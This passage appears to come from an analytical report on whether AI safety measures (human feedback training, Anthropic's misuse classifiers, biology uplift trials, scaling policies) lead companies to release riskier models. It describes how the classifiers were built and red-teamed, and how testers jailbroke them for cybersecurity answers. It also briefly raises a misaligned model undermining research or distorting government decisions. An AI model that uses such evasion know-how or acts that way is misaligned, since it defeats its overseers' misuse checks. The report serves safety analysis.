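In a footnote, he "wildly" guesses that his work on human feedback and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

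### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disputed the claim about profits. He thought human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and had brought powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer.

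Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a chatbot that anyone could use easily, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training it only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have caused a slowdown of one to four weeks.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it seems. Habryka's $10 billion was 2–5% of his estimate of total AI investment in 2023, and Christiano agreed that an increase of that size was plausible and might speed up AI by one or two weeks. Habryka multiplied the effect by three to five because he expected much of the money to go directly into building artificial general intelligence. He also worried that more companies would join the race and that regulation would become harder. They disagreed more about how much of any speed-up to blame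 on human feedback, which was at least four to eight weeks by Habryka's numbers and a small part of one to four weeks by Christiano's.

The InstructGPT results favour Habryka on the narrower question of quality. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, so it is hard to say that the baseline did "nearly as well". But text-davinci-002 is a stronger alternative than that baseline, because OpenAI trained it on answers that people had rated highly. Christiano had seen only modest differences between it and text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning. One commenter who used these models most days found that the big improvement came with text-davinci-002. That comparison is also imperfect, because text-davinci-002 had a newer underlying model than GPT-3.

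Schulman's account supports both sides. He told Manke that he took up human feedback after the safety team applied it to summarising text, because he saw the research's potential. This supports Habryka's view that the safety team's work led to ChatGPT. Christiano answered that Schulman was already an expert in reinforcement learning who wanted to build useful things, and would have done this or something equally good. Habryka doubted that, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from the technique if Christiano had warned him that it would speed up commercial AI.

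Another critic argued that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot. Timing matters for the harm as well as the benefit, and he conceded that being early had helped less than he had hoped. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on much smaller models, and underestimated the required size by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop human feedback and worked on something else.

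Nearly all of this concerns spillover, but the offset channel came up when Bing's chatbot, Sydney, misbehaved a few weeks later. Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and took it as evidence that companies needed human feedback to have a product at all. Others thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without human feedback did not. One commenter suggested, as a "pretty uninformed" guess, that human feedback makes little difference to a model's good answers and more to how often it gives bad ones. If companies decide what to release largely by how well they can prevent bad answers, the technique would have sped up releases mainly by making them feel safe enough. The faster releases would then offset a reduction in the risk of scandal more than in the risk of catastrophe.

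Comparing models can't settle this, because the question is what companies would have done without the technique. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a 2023 paper, argues that companies should be more open about how they use human feedback, so that outsiders can track technical progress. Even full disclosure of the training wouldn't cover the decision to release a model. Minutes of the meetings at which OpenAI approved ChatGPT and GPT-4 would be better evidence, if they recorded what the company was prepared to release and what it was waiting for. But they couldn't show what would have happened later. If Christiano is right that a slower start leads to a faster catch-up, releasing ChatGPT six months later might have delayed powerful AI very little.

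## Misuse classifiers and the release of stronger Claude models

A misuse classifier is a second, usually smaller AI model that screens what people ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers, and stops the exchange if it detects dangerous content, such as help with making a chemical weapon. Its effect on release decisions is easier to interpret than that of human feedback, which made chatbots both safer and more useful. A classifier doesn't make the chatbot more capable, and it makes the product slightly worse for customers because it uses extra computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. If a company releases a model sooner because it has a classifier, the reason must be that the risk now seems acceptable to the company or to someone with power over it.

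In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that introduced its classifiers, Anthropic explained that it wanted better defences so that it could safely deploy more capable models. Its policy allowed it to deploy such models as long as it could reduce the risks to acceptable levels.

### How the classifiers work and what they cost

Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get past this training with prompts known as jailbreaks. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need reliable help with most of them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built their defence against universal jailbreaks in four steps:

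1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone to buy or purify restricted chemicals is not.
2. They used a language model without safety training to write many questions and answers of both kinds.
3. They translated and rephrased these examples, and added attacks that another model had generated.
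4. They trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. They included ordinary harmless questions in the training so that the classifiers would not block too much.

The second classifier updates its estimate of the danger with each new piece of the answer, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 participants to attack a prototype, a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

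Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. Running the model took 23.7% more computing power. In a public trial in February 2025, for the first five days nobody got Claude to answer all the questions. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier for attackers than real use would be, because they could check at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the trial.

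A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described a version that needs less computing power. The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. This cut successful attacks by more than half but raised computing use by 50%. They then added a probe, a check that needs much less computing because it reads calculations Claude already performs while writing. Only exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious go to the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the peer-reviewed paper on this system, reports that it adds one fortieth as much computing as the single classifier, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of about 1% extra. The system refused 5 in every 10,000 harmless requests, compared with about 38 for the first version. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness but no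 universal jailbreak.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds and requires stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that reaches one. The relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards include real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that search past conversations for jailbreaks, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

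Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need misuse classifiers, but Anthropic prepared them because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold for requiring them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It first used them when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. But its policy also covered models that it could not show to be well below the threshold, and Opus 4 was one of these.

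Anthropic therefore judged the risk of Opus 4 without safeguards to be uncertain rather than high. A critical post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, describes the policy's central promise as not releasing a model that is too risky until sufficient safeguards are in place. If the classifiers had not been ready, Anthropic could have kept that promise either by testing Opus 4 for longer, in the hope of showing that it was well below the threshold, or by holding the model back until the safeguards were ready. More testing might have taken weeks, but waiting for the safeguards would have taken months, since the human test of the prototype alone lasted two months and the prototype still needed a lot of work afterwards.

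The classifiers probably led to an earlier release of Opus 4, unless further testing would have cleared it quickly. In that case, the public got the same model at almost the same time with more protection, and any speedup offset little or none of that benefit.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

The evidence for an offset is much stronger for 2026 models. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It restricted access because the model was far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software weaknesses without human help. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer models of this level to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

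On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to the public with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Two more classifiers screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another system and for work on building advanced AI models. When a request sets off a classifier, Anthropic's apps send it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user.

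Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models states that the new safeguards "enable us to safely release it for general use". Anthropic prioritized the classifiers' ability to catch harmful requests over their precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and planned to reduce false alarms after the launch. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic therefore had a finished model before it had enough safeguards, and the staff it moved to safety work also helped it release sooner.

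This sequence fits the fixed-risk rule better than the other two. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back, then accepted more blocked requests than in any earlier launch so that it could release the rest of the model's abilities. A company with no restraint would have sold the model to everyone in April, and one with a fixed safety budget would have given up the usual amount of usefulness and launched regardless of the risk.

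*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that Anthropic did not find it easy to release a model of this level. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, however, reports that some observers suspected the company of emphasizing safety to persuade customers that it had the most powerful technology, though the article itself finds the split into two versions reasonable. Cost may also have played a part. When Fable 5 came back after a suspension in June, many subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and after a week they had to pay for it with credits. This suggests that the model was expensive to run, which would be a reason to limit access even if it were harmless.

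### The risk with and without safeguards

The system card covers several kinds of risk, and the classifiers affected them differently.

| Risk | The model without the new safeguards (Mythos 5) | The public version (Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Built a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on a version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine | About as capable as Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8% |
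| Known chemical and biological weapons | Treated as able to give significant help to people with basic training | Low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Could significantly help well-resourced groups | Low, but higher than for any earlier model |
| Harm from the model's own misaligned actions | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview | The same overall judgement, with two more ways for harm to occur |

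In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept the risk of the public version close to a level it had already accepted. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at one set of hacking tasks, after an average of 27 steps, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. Customers still got a better model for everything else. Trammell's model doesn't allow for this, because in it a developer that wants more capability must accept the dangerous abilities along with the useful ones. A classifier can separate the two, which lets a company release a stronger model without using up the whole safety gain.

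But this depends on the classifiers holding, because without them Fable 5 is better at hacking than Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not expect them to be unbreakable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a jailbreak for single cybersecurity questions within hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks.

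The biological risk increased. In one exercise, Anthropic asked biologists working with AI experts to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In other tests, Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas and often carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell just short of its threshold for helping to create new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It still added the biology classifiers.

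It also thought that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Neither classifiers nor limiting access to trusted partners reduces this risk, because it exists as soon as the company has trained the model.

The last row of the table shows a risk that is missed if the offset is measured only by misuse. A misaligned model might undermine research at other AI companies or distort government decisions, and Anthropic counted both as additional dangers of releasing the model to the public. The misuse classifiers made that release possible but did not make the model better aligned.

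None of this shows that Anthropic held risk constant in every area. It still called the new model's biological risk "low" but acknowledged that the risk was higher than before, so by that measure the company's response more than offset the safety gain. The written thresholds don't explain the decision either. In cybersecurity, Anthropic added safeguards even though Mythos 5 was still in the lower of the company's two risk categories, so in practice it sometimes tolerated less risk than its written rules allowed.

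### Suspension, looser filters and the 5.1 models

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls and told Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

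According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, about 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

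If Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier reduced the danger very little, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. But it helped satisfy the government, so it is an example of the outside pressure that Redwood Research describes. The government's risk tolerance was the one that mattered in June, and it had changed within three days of the launch.

In August Anthropic relaxed the biology filters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. Customers benefited without added risk if the classifiers had become more precise, but part of the safety gain was lost if some of the newly allowed requests were risky. We can't tell which happened from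 the drop in blocks alone, because it doesn't measure how many harmful requests now get through.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again a public and a restricted version of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable yet. This time the public and the partners got their versions at the same time. Anthropic could reuse the method for a stronger model less than three months later.

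### How much earlier the public got the models

Anthropic released a model of this level to the public between six and ten weeks after the first Glasswing partners got one, and work on its classifiers was well under way during that wait. The classifiers saved the time between June and the date when the company would have released such a model without them. That date depends on what would have ended the wait.

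Without the classifiers, competition might still have led Anthropic to release a model as strong as Mythos Preview to the public. Omni's *Anthropic senarelägger släpp*, a Swedish news report, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival had sold an equally strong model three to six months after April, and Anthropic had then followed, the public release would have come between July and October. In that case the classifiers brought it forward by one to four months.

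Without the classifiers, Anthropic might have waited until it had developed another safeguard. Refusal training alone would probably not have been enough, because it stopped only 14% of the attacks in the 2025 test. Fable 5 came 16 months after the first classifier paper. At that pace, a replacement started in April 2026 would have been ready in August 2027, so the classifiers would have saved more than a year.

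Classifiers as a whole seem more likely to have saved one to four months, because a company would find it hard to keep a finished model off the market once a competitor was selling a similar one. The 2026 classifier improvements probably saved much less time, since Anthropic could have launched with older classifiers that cost more to run.

### Systems that would have come out anyway

Classifiers also protect models that Anthropic would have released anyway. The company has used the ASL-3 classifiers on all its recent leading models, including ones no stronger than models already on sale. This affects the size of the offset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Opus 4.8 carries a misuse risk of 10 units without classifiers and 2 with them, and that a model like Mythos carries 50 without and 8 with.

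- If the company would have sold only Opus 4.8, classifiers create a safety gain of 8 units. By releasing the stronger model, the company raises the risk from 2 to 8, which cancels three quarters of the gain. The public still ends up slightly safer, at 8 instead of 10.
- If the company would have sold the stronger model anyway, the risk falls from 50 to 8 and nothing is offset.

The first case is closer to what happened with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did hold the model back. The second is at least as plausible for Opus 4. Both cases assume that classifiers greatly reduce the risk of weaker models. If a weaker model carried almost no risk without classifiers, they would remove very little, and releasing a stronger model could easily add more risk than they removed.

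A defender of the classifiers can also reply that rivals would soon have reached the same level, so holding Fable 5 back would have protected the public only briefly. In June 2026 no public rival had reached it. On a test of exploiting weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available points and GPT-5.5 earned 34%. Rivals were catching up, but their release dates may depend on safeguards too. OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber features of its GPT-6 Astra model when it launched in September. If OpenAI was willing to launch only because of that restriction, then without such methods Astra would also have come later, and Anthropic would have faced less pressure to follow.

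Releasing a strong model can also help rivals catch up. Anthropic said it uses classifiers against building advanced AI models because it did not want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. The restriction also protects Anthropic's business, which is why *Behold Mythos!* objected to it.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next generation of models by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company moved the start of training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its protection of model weights and its alignment standards first. Omni adds that researchers will have 14 days to study a new model before anyone uses it to develop a stronger one. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, the company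 has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and more than 100 will follow. In January it will review its progress and extend the delay if it is not satisfied, so training can begin sooner if those employees work faster.

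## Better measurement under a fixed threshold: a laboratory trial of AI help

A company decides whether a model needs misuse classifiers by estimating what the model could help people do, and this estimate may be too high or too low. Research that improves the estimate can therefore change what a company releases without making any system safer. Biology is a good example, because the main worry is that a chatbot could guide a beginner through work that normally takes years of training. Until 2025, nobody had tested this in a laboratory with more than about ten people.

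### 153 beginners in a laboratory

AI models began to outperform specialists on written biology tests in early 2025. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether beginners could use such knowledge to get results in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading AI companies.

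The trial lasted eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received no training beyond safety rules and a short course on using AI models. The researchers gave them goals, an equipped laboratory and a stock list that included materials they didn't need.

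The tasks represented the steps a scientist takes to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many people would complete the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks.

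| What the estimate covers | Success with AI compared with internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, pooled analysis | 1.32 times | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, pooled analysis | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The pooled analysis puts the chance that AI helps at all with a typical task at about 86%. Other results also point to some help. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

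### Why the result settles so little

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

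The interval is so wide that the trial can't rule out AI raising beginners' success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, or lowering it. There is also no agreed figure for how much help is dangerous, so even a precise result would have left companies arguing about whether it showed too much.

The trial could also overstate or understate how much AI helps real attackers. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker might get more out of the models than the participants did. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology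 RCT*, written by a member of the research team, adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that AI helped beginners much more than the laboratory trial did. They gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them. A company that relied on this study would conclude that AI helps beginners a great deal, but the laboratory trial might lead it to conclude that AI helps them little or not at all.

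### OpenAI's precaution

OpenAI had to choose a level of protection before the trial had any results. On 17 July 2025, three weeks after the participants started work, it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its users. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, OpenAI's threshold for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It also says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

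OpenAI's tests showed only a small change. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review, found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 and other earlier models. The model was no better at virology troubleshooting, and it still scored below the typical expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. The clearest improvement came in a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, with ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the model would help graduate students most and that beginners would still lack practical skill. They also thought some of its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

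OpenAI explained that its earlier models had been nearly at the threshold, and that several minor improvements could together push a model over it. This is a sensible reason for caution when tests are too imprecise to distinguish one model from the next. A company that compares each new model only with the last one may then never notice that a model has crossed the threshold.

The classification brought extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), these included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. The magazine also quoted an OpenAI staff member who believed that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same classification for the same reason. Anthropic had also applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May without establishing that the model needed them.

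Uncertainty therefore led both companies to protect their models more. A precise trial showing that AI gave beginners no help might have led them to protect the models less, because it would have removed the reason for the safeguards.

### What developers did with the trial

Six days after the trial was published, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cited it as an example of inconclusive evidence. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported the trial to get better evidence but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished. Anthropic kept its safeguards in place.

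No developer seems to have loosened its safeguards because of the trial. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology filters in August 2026, it said it was trying to reduce false alarms.

GovAI recommends running a trial every six months and says the main obstacle is finding skilled staff, not money. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes the closest substitute, an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA, and that 2026 models were more accurate.

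This changes what the trial implies for newer models. If the beginners failed mainly because they lacked practical skill, better advice would help them only a little. If they failed because the advice was wrong, a 2026 model could help them much more than the trial suggests. But only another laboratory trial could show whether beginners can use more accurate advice.

### A 2% limit and two kinds of error

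How better measurement affects risk depends on what was wrong with the old estimate. Suppose a developer accepts a risk of at most 2% per release. Because its estimates are imprecise, it releases a system only if the estimated risk plus a margin for error is under 2%. The margin is 1.645 times the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error). With this margin, a system whose true risk is exactly 2% has a 5% chance of being released.

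If the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, the margin is 0.82 points and the highest estimate the developer can accept is 1.18%. If better tests then cut the standard error to 0.1 points, the margin shrinks to 0.16 points and the developer can accept an estimate of 1.84%. The estimated risk it will accept has risen by more than half, although its limit is the same and no system has become safer.

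In the report's first example, risk was capability divided by safety. With safety at 5, this developer could move from capability 5.9 to 9.2. It had been holding back to allow for its own ignorance, and better tests gave it less reason to do so. Safety stayed the same, so the increase in capability didn't offset a safety gain.

The table shows how often the developer would release systems of different true risk, assuming that its risk estimates are as likely to be too high as too low and that their errors follow a bell curve.

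| True risk of the system | Chance of release, standard error 0.5 points | Chance of release, standard error 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 1.5% | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 2.0% | 5% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 0.4% | Almost 0% |

Better tests block slightly more of the systems over the limit and let through many more of those under it. If 2% is a reasonable limit, this is an improvement, because the developer had been withholding useful systems that met its own standard. If the limit is too loose, as in the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe, the public was better off with the imprecise tests.

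The result is different if the developer's estimate is consistently too low. Suppose its tests miss one way the system could cause harm, so it releases the system believing the risk is 2% when it is really 5%. Better tests would reveal the 5% and stop the release. If the developer then added safeguards until the risk really was 2%, the public would bear three percentage points less risk under the same limit.

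There is some evidence that companies err in this direction. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about such limits. The experts generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking, and that companies may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. If so, better measurement would usually reduce risk, especially if someone other than the company did the measuring.

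In biology, however, experts in 2025 overestimated how well people with AI help would do in the trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results: 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, more than five times the actual figure. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

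The researchers also asked for the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The danger itself was the same before and after they read the results. A developer that used the median as its estimate and had a fixed tolerance of 0.3% would have gained room to take more risk. (The forecast covers outbreaks that have nothing to do with AI, so a real developer could not use it so directly.)

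### When developers' estimates differ

If the example had several developers instead of one, risk would depend on the spread of their estimates of the danger as well as the average, provided the commenter on Trammell's post was right that the developer who sees the least danger will probably go ahead first. Evidence that brought their estimates closer together would then reduce risk even if it made nobody's system safer.

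Suppose that five developers can each build a system with a true risk of 3%, and that each will release it if its own estimate is below 2%, with no margin for error. Their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of one percentage point. Each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the system is acceptable, but the chance that at least one does so is 58%. If they kept the same 2% limit but shared their results and all relied on the average, the standard error would fall to 0.45 points and the chance of any release to about 1%.

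The forecasting study somewhat supports the idea that shared evidence narrows disagreement. Before the forecasters saw the trial's results, the middle half of their estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Afterward, the range was much narrower. But Parry and colleagues also showed them each other's forecasts, so the trial's results may not explain all of the narrowing. The forecasters also had no product to sell, which makes it easier to change one's mind.

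Sharing evidence has the drawback that more developers release their systems when the true risk is below the limit. If that risk were 1.5%, an average of 3.5 of the five developers would release when working separately, and 4.3 when relying on the shared average. Sharing also makes a mistake in the evidence more dangerous, because if all five relied on one trial that greatly understated the danger, they would all release, including those whose own tests would have made them hold back. The laboratory trial could have misled them in this way if they had applied its result to 2026 models.

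Agreeing on the risk doesn't help either if developers accept different amounts of it. A company willing to accept a 5% risk would release a system with an estimated 3% risk, however good the evidence for that estimate was. Publishing test results can also reveal how capable a rival's model is, which can intensify a close race.

Companies may not agree on what the evidence means, either. Anthropic hoped its capability thresholds would help build an industry consensus about risk, but reports that this mostly didn't happen. Since it wasn't sure that its own models had passed the thresholds, it had a weak case for asking others to act. The laboratory trial could easily lead to similar disagreement, because a company that wants to go ahead can cite the 5.2% and 6.6%, while a cautious one can cite the estimate of 1.42.

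Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will also work with it. One of the lab's two aims is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. If it runs larger trials on current models, three leading developers could base their risk estimates on the same results. But up to two thirds of the lab's money would come from companies whose products it might have to call dangerous. The developer that most underestimates the risk could also easily be one that doesn't take part.

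## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026: did the stated limit stay put?

Anthropic's capability thresholds come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, first published in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy eight times. A developer with a fixed risk tolerance would update such a policy as its tests and safeguards improved but wouldn't accept more risk, so the revisions are evidence about whether Anthropic's tolerance is fixed.

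### The promise to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their abilities were and listed the protections each level needed. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to protect them. For training, the procedure was:

1. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power a model would have needed without better training methods) and at least every three months.
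2. It would design the tests to give a warning early, aiming for a margin of a sixfold increase before the danger point.
3. After a warning, it would continue training only if the next level's protections against theft of the model were ready.
4. If they weren't, it would pause and investigate. If the warning proved premature, it could write new tests and carry on. Otherwise it would wait for the protections.

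This is close to the fixed-risk rule. Anthropic expected that if safety work fell behind, it would train models that only just passed the tests and then stop until the protections caught up. A safety advance would let it resume scaling. This offset was part of the design. When Anthropic announced the policy, it presented the need to solve safety problems before scaling further as an advantage, because the prospect of a stronger model was meant to motivate the safety work.

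Anthropic also measured a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, leaving other companies' language models out of that baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. It expected to loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

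Progress outside the company could still loosen the requirements. If the world's defences against biological attack improved, for example, Anthropic might move a model from level 3 back to level 2. A fixed-risk developer would do the same, because the model would then add less danger.

### A limit without a number

Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't give a probability of catastrophe that the company would accept. In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but didn't quantify those levels. The thresholds describe what a model can do, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, so any constant tolerance behind them has to be inferred.

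Risk can rise even if the thresholds and safeguards stay the same. Suppose again that risk in percent is capability divided by safety, and that a company must raise safety to 5 once capability reaches 10. The risk at that threshold is 2%. If the company then builds a model with capability 15, still below the next threshold, it can keep safety at 5 without breaking any rule, and the risk rises to 3%.

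The pace of releases is another gap, because rules about individual models don't limit the hazard. Anthropic has begun to address this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company thinks rules against dangerous releases may also need to cover the speed of research.

Anthropic has also changed which events it counts as catastrophes. In 2023 a catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by a model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits the term to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A promise to keep catastrophic risk low therefore covers fewer events than it did. The practical effect may be small, because the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons still cover disasters well short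 of extinction.

### Changes before the big rewrite

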